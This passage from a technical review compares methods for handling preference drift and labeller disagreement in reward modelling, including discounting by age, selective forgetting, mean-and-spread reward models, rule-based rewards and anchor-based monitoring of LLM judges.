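The discount can change which response the pooled labels favour. Suppose a company collects the same number of drug-dose labels at every step and reverses its rule after step 80. With equal weights, 80% of the labels follow the old rule and 68% of all labels favour the refusal. With the discount, the old labels carry 35% of the total weight, and the weighted share favouring the refusal falls to 41%.

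The right discount depends on how much preferences have changed. For a simplified class of policies, Son and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one when γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), where B is an upper bound on the total change in preferences and d is the number of features. If B is four times as large, γ should be twice as far from 1, for example 0.90 instead of 0.95. A developer rarely knows B in advance. Halving the limit also takes 16 times as many labels, while standard methods need four times as many when preferences stay the same.

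### Results with simulated drift

Son and colleagues built three datasets with a known change and used them to fine-tune Llama 2 7B, a small language model.

| Source of the prompts | Labels at first | Labels later | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions | Preferences in the United States | Preferences in Germany, Japan or Brazil | Gradual |
| UltraFeedback, a set of general requests | Choices of one reward model | Choices of another reward model | Sudden |
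| The harmlessness part of HH-RLHF | A reward model's helpfulness score | The same model's safety score | Sudden or gradual |

They then measured how often the trained policy ranked two responses in the order that the latest standard required. On the survey questions, NS-DPO was right more than 60% of the time and ordinary DPO about 55%. On the other two datasets, the gap reached about 20 points when the change came late and affected nearly all the pairs. When the change affected 70% of pairs or fewer, the two methods did about equally well on UltraFeedback.

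These changes are extreme. In the hardest UltraFeedback test, every label from before the change contradicted the new standard, whereas a new rule against padding, for example, would reverse only some labels. Reward models supplied the labels for two of the datasets, so those labels lack the inconsistency of human labels.

On HH-RLHF, the researchers chose the date of the sudden change and used it to calculate the discount. For a change at step 81, their formula gives γ ≈ 0.76, which reduces a label from that date to less than 1% of its original weight. A developer who knew this much about a change could instead find the older labels that the new rule affects and relabel them.

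Adding the time step to each prompt did not work as well. Son and colleagues tried this so that the model could in principle learn a separate standard for each period, but the results were much like those of ordinary DPO. The test predictions were for step 101, which did not appear in the training data.

They also compared discounting with a sliding window, which ignores all labels older than a cutoff. In a small synthetic test, the window did about as well as discounting if it covered only the period after the change, and worse if it included earlier labels. Discounting was less sensitive to its setting, with accuracy above 80% for γ from 0.5 to 0.97.

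When preferences did not drift, NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback. Son and colleagues conclude that developers can use it safely even when they do not know whether preferences have changed. One dataset is weak evidence for that advice. By a standard formula for weighted data, a discount of 0.95 over 100 steps leaves about as much information as 39% of the labels would give if weighted equally. This was apparently enough for UltraFeedback, but the loss might matter for a project with few labels on a subject.

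### What discounting by age discards

If a company changes only its rule on drug doses, its old labels on arithmetic and translation remain valid, but NS-DPO reduces their weight too. If labellers covered translation only in the first 20 of 100 steps, each translation label would keep less than 2% of its original weight at γ = 0.95. The policy could then get worse at translation, even though only the rule on drug doses had changed.

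*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) tested a more selective method on PRISM, the dataset of people's ratings of AI responses. The system chooses which of four responses to show a user, then learns only from the user's rating of that response. Each rating normally increases the system's certainty about responses with similar features. If its prediction error exceeds the recent average for that user, the system reduces its certainty about only those features and explores them again.

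To simulate drift, they reversed some users' ratings, so that the best response became the worst. The table shows the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, after half of the users had changed preferences.

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| PEARL, with selective forgetting | 0.641 |
| The same system without selective forgetting | 0.616 |
| Best sliding window | 0.560 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |

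A version that heavily discounted all past ratings scored about 6 points below PEARL, and one that discounted them more mildly did no better than the system without selective forgetting. When nobody's preferences changed, PEARL scored 0.681, close to the 0.684 of a system that always picked the response with the highest predicted rating.

This supports correcting a model where it makes mistakes instead of weakening everything it has learned. But the experiment reversed all of a user's tastes at once, while Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy motivate the method with a user who changes one taste and keeps the rest. A company that changes one rule is closer to the second case. PEARL also needs a steady supply of current ratings, whereas NS-DPO needs only dates. A reward model developer could borrow PEARL's idea by collecting a few new labels on each subject and discounting old labels only where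 the model predicts the new ones badly.

Discounting labels by age also gives the most weight to recent drift in raters' standards. For example, raters may become stricter when harmful responses become rare.

### Training on the split between labellers

Discounting labels by age assumes that the newer of two conflicting labels is better, which makes no sense if two people simply have different tastes. A developer can instead train on a soft label, the share of labellers who preferred each response. But Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on soft labels can express a split only as a small gap between two scores, so it gives the same small gap to two dull responses that nobody can tell apart and to two responses that people strongly disagree about.

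Soft labels may not produce small gaps on contested pairs, either. *Diverging Preferences* compares reward models trained with a single combined label per pair to models trained with every labeller's choice, which is equivalent to a soft label. The models were based on Llama 3 8B and trained on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. On MultiPref, using every choice lowered the model's average confidence from 79% to 67% on pairs where labellers agreed, and from 66% to 58% on pairs that most labellers called a tie. The model became less confident on both kinds of pair but still did not separate contested pairs from agreed ones.

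A regression model that predicts scores from 1 to 5 had a similar problem. After training on combined HelpSteer2 scores, it scored two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when labellers agreed on which was better, and 0.86 points apart when most called them equal. When labellers sharply disagreed, the average gap was 1.34 points, closer to the gap for agreement.

### Predicting a mean and a spread

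*Diverging Preferences* therefore also tests reward models that predict a range of scores for each response. The main version treats each score as a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation. To predict a label, the model subtracts one response's curve from the other's. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference.

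Suppose response A's mean score is one point higher than B's. The table shows the predicted labels for a small and a large spread, assuming the two scores vary independently.

| Spread of each score | A significantly better | A slightly better | Tie | B better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 52% | 22% | 2% |
| 2 | 43% | 14% | 13% | 30% |

A single-score model would record only that A is one point ahead. With the larger spread, the model also predicts that nearly a third of people would choose B. Training adjusts the means and spreads until the predicted percentages are close to the labellers' actual ones.

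The researchers tested whether each model could identify pairs that labellers strongly disagreed on. The detection score below is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen pair of this kind as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair that labellers agreed on, so guessing gives 0.5. For single-score models, the researchers treated a smaller gap between the two responses' scores as a sign of disagreement. Accuracy is the share of labellers' choices that the model predicted.

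| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, earlier training method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, new training method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
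| Predicted share of each rating from 1 to 5 | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The single-score models were slightly worse than chance at detecting disagreement, because they tended to give contested responses wider score gaps than agreed ones. The new mean-and-spread model improved detection without losing accuracy. The earlier method, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, did not account for ties or the strength of preferences, and was much worse at predicting labellers' choices.

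A detection score of 0.615 is still low for practical use. If 110 of 1,000 pairs were contested, a threshold that caught about 37 of them would also flag nearly 180 agreed pairs, assuming the model's divisiveness scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. A developer could use these flags to decide where to buy more labels, but they are wrong too often to justify deleting labels.

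### Fixing the scale of the spread

Mean-and-spread models have a mathematical weakness, which Fang and colleagues set out to fix. If the model knows only who won each comparison, then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where r is the mean, s is the spread and Φ gives the area under a bell curve up to a point. Doubling every mean and every spread leaves the probability unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether the spreads are large or small in absolute terms. Labellers also compare only responses to the same prompt, so the scale could differ from one prompt to the next.

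The remedy is to ask labellers whether each response, judged on its own, is above a low threshold for quality and whether it is above a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of judgments place a response above the low threshold and 50% place it above the high one, its mean must be 1 and its spread 1. If 98% place it above the low threshold and 50% above the high one, its mean is still 1 but its spread is about 0.5. Fang and colleagues prove that two such thresholds are enough to determine both the mean and the spread. The ratings of "slightly" and "significantly" better in *Diverging Preferences* probably help in a similar way, since they attach fixed distances to the labels.

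Fang and colleagues report consistent improvements over other methods on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They found these improvements both in tests of the reward models and in the responses of language models trained or selected with them. But preference datasets rarely contain quality judgments of single responses, so the researchers generated them with other reward models or AI judges. One model's judgment of a response does not show how much people disagree about it. If that model learned from outdated labels, it could also pass the old standard on to the new model.

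### Why a spread does not reveal its cause

A large spread and a pooled percentage can both show that labels conflict, but not why. If labellers split 50–50 on a refusal to give a drug dose, the reward model learns the same spread whether they clicked at random, held opposing values or followed different versions of the rule.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a related model, which assigns a probability to each of several ratings. Unlike a bell curve, this distribution can have two peaks, one for people who love a response and another for people who hate it. The paper interprets a wide distribution as a sign that the model is uncertain, and also presents the distribution's shape as a way to capture disagreement among labellers. Both interpretations are reasonable, but a developer cannot tell from a wide distribution which one applies. Even two peaks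 can come either from two groups of people who disagree or from labels made under an old rule and a new one.

Developers need to know why labels disagree because each cause needs a different remedy. Soft labels, for instance, preserve not only lasting differences in values but also the influence of outdated rules.

### Recomputing scores from written rules

Mu and colleagues' rule-based rewards replace part of the human labelling with calculations that a developer can repeat after a rule change, so less data needs relabelling.

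The developer first breaks the rules into simple statements about a response, such as "it refuses the request" or "it criticises the user". A language model acting as the grader estimates the probability that each statement is true, and a formula computes a weighted sum of these probabilities. The developer sets the weights so that responses that follow the rules score above those that break them, then adds this sum to the score of an ordinary reward model trained for helpfulness.

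Suppose a refusal to give a drug dose has a 95% probability of matching the statement "it refuses the request". If the old rule gives that statement a weight of 2 and the new rule gives it −2, the refusal goes from gaining 1.9 points to losing 1.9. The grader scores new responses during training, so there are no stored verdicts about refusals to become outdated. The helpfulness model still depends on stored labels and could keep an outdated preference for padding if no written rule covers padding.

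The calculation works only if the grader answers the new question correctly. A change of weight, as in this example, requires little of the grader. But if the wording of a statement changes, or if an AI judge is prompted to apply a whole rule at once, the grader has to respond to the revised text.

### When the criterion is reversed

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* using HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judged whether responses by two other models, Gemma and Llama, to 1,000 conversations met the criteria. The researchers had a language model rewrite the criteria to mean the opposite. Because the conversation and response stayed the same, they expected the verdict to flip.

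| Verdicts on the original and reversed criteria | Gemma's responses | Llama's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict flipped | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Violated" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| "Satisfied" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Bagaria and colleagues conclude that the judge responds poorly to a change of criterion. The table also suggests a more specific problem, which is that the judge seldom marked any criterion as satisfied. If its verdicts on a criterion and its opposite had been random, with the same overall rates of "satisfied", they would have differed about 17% of the time for Gemma's responses and 33% for Llama's, which are almost exactly the observed rates. The judge's verdict on a criterion therefore gave practically no information about its verdict on the opposite criterion.

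Some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct. For example, if a criterion requires the right starting dose of a drug and the reversed version requires a wrong one, a response that never mentions the drug meets neither. The researchers checked the rewritten criteria by hand, but this check would not exclude such cases.

A second test changed the response instead. For each of 493 criteria, a language model wrote one response meant to satisfy the criterion and another meant to violate it. The judge identified which was which in 37.7% of cases, gave both the same verdict in 44.4%, and reversed them in 17.8%, so it was unreliable even when the standard had not changed.

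These rates describe one small model, and stronger judges may do much better. Even so, a developer should not assume that editing the judge's instructions updates its scores. Before training, the developer can collect responses on which the old and new rules conflict, have people label them under the new rule, and check that the judge's verdicts change to match.

AI judges can also introduce preferences that nobody wrote down. *Diverging Preferences* tested a widely used judging prompt on MultiPref pairs. The AI judge picked a winner in 74% of the pairs on which people disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed. When people disagreed about whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge favoured the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Replacing old human labels with such verdicts would remove the visible disagreement and might also add a new bias towards compliance.

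### Telling a changed judge from a changed model

Even an accurate judge can change when its provider updates it. If a policy's scores then fall, the policy may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these cases with a fixed set of anchors, which are responses that people have already scored. The judge rescores one anchor after every few new responses. The policy cannot affect the anchors, so a growing gap between the judge's scores and the human scores for them means the judge has changed.

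Li's method keeps two running totals of evidence for each of five qualities, such as helpfulness, with one total for each direction of change. Each total starts at 1, grows when the gap moves away from its original value, and shrinks otherwise. The method raises an alarm when any of the ten totals reaches 100. If the judge has not changed, each total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10% however long the monitoring continues.

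A separate monitor watches the scores of new responses. If only that monitor raises an alarm, the method attributes the change to the policy. If the anchor alarm comes first, or within a set number of responses after the other alarm, the method attributes the change to the judge. The method waits because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new responses, which can set off the new-response alarm before the anchor alarm.

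Li tested the method on HelpSteer2 and on summaries of Reddit posts, using 200 anchors and checking one after every five responses. The table shows how many of 60 or 120 simulated runs the method attributed correctly.

| Change | HelpSteer2 | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| A newer, more lenient model replaced the judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| The judge received a stricter prompt | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

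The second row uses a waiting period of 300 responses. With a period of 50, the method wrongly identified the system as the cause in 29 of the 120 HelpSteer2 runs. Response quality also actually fell in half of the runs. The method still counts "judge" as the right answer in those runs, so a developer has to repair the judge and then test the policy again.

The method can fail when it has too few anchors. In a test that simulated a harsher judge, using 50 anchors and a check after every 20 responses, the method wrongly attributed the change in scores to the system in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs. Repeated significance tests on recent scores, a common alternative, raised false alarms in 75% of HelpSteer2 runs in which nothing had changed.

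Li's method depends on the human scores for the anchors remaining correct. When a company revises its rules, those scores can become outdated, and a judge that correctly follows the new rules will then diverge from them and set off an alarm. The company therefore has to rescore the 200 anchor responses with each new version of the guidelines, though this is far fewer than a whole preference dataset. The same approach could help separate drift among human labellers from changes in the responses they compare, provided the labellers do not remember the anchors.

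### Remedies compared

| Remedy | Information needed | Failure it corrects | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount labels by age | Dates | Old labels outweigh new ones | Valid old labels lose weight, and recent drift gains it |
| Forget selectively, as in PEARL | User identities and current ratings | The model stays confident in predictions that have become wrong | It reacts to errors without identifying their cause |
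| Train on soft labels | Several labels per pair | A majority label hides the minority | Outdated votes still count, and a dispute can look like a tie |
| Predict a mean and a spread | Several labels per pair, with strength ratings or quality bars | A single score hides disagreement | Detection is weak, and the cause remains unknown |
| Ask the same labellers again | Labeller identities and repeated items | Inconsistency passes for lasting disagreement | People can consistently apply an outdated rule |
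| Relabel the affected pairs | Guideline versions and a way to find the pairs a rule affects | Old verdicts contradict the current rule | New labellers can still disagree or make mistakes |
| Recompute scores from written rules | Current rules and a hand-labelled test set | Stored verdicts go out of date | The grader may misapply the new rule, and unwritten standards remain |
| Monitor the judge with anchors | Current human scores on a fixed set of responses | A changed judge looks like a worse policy | The anchors themselves go out of date when the rules change |
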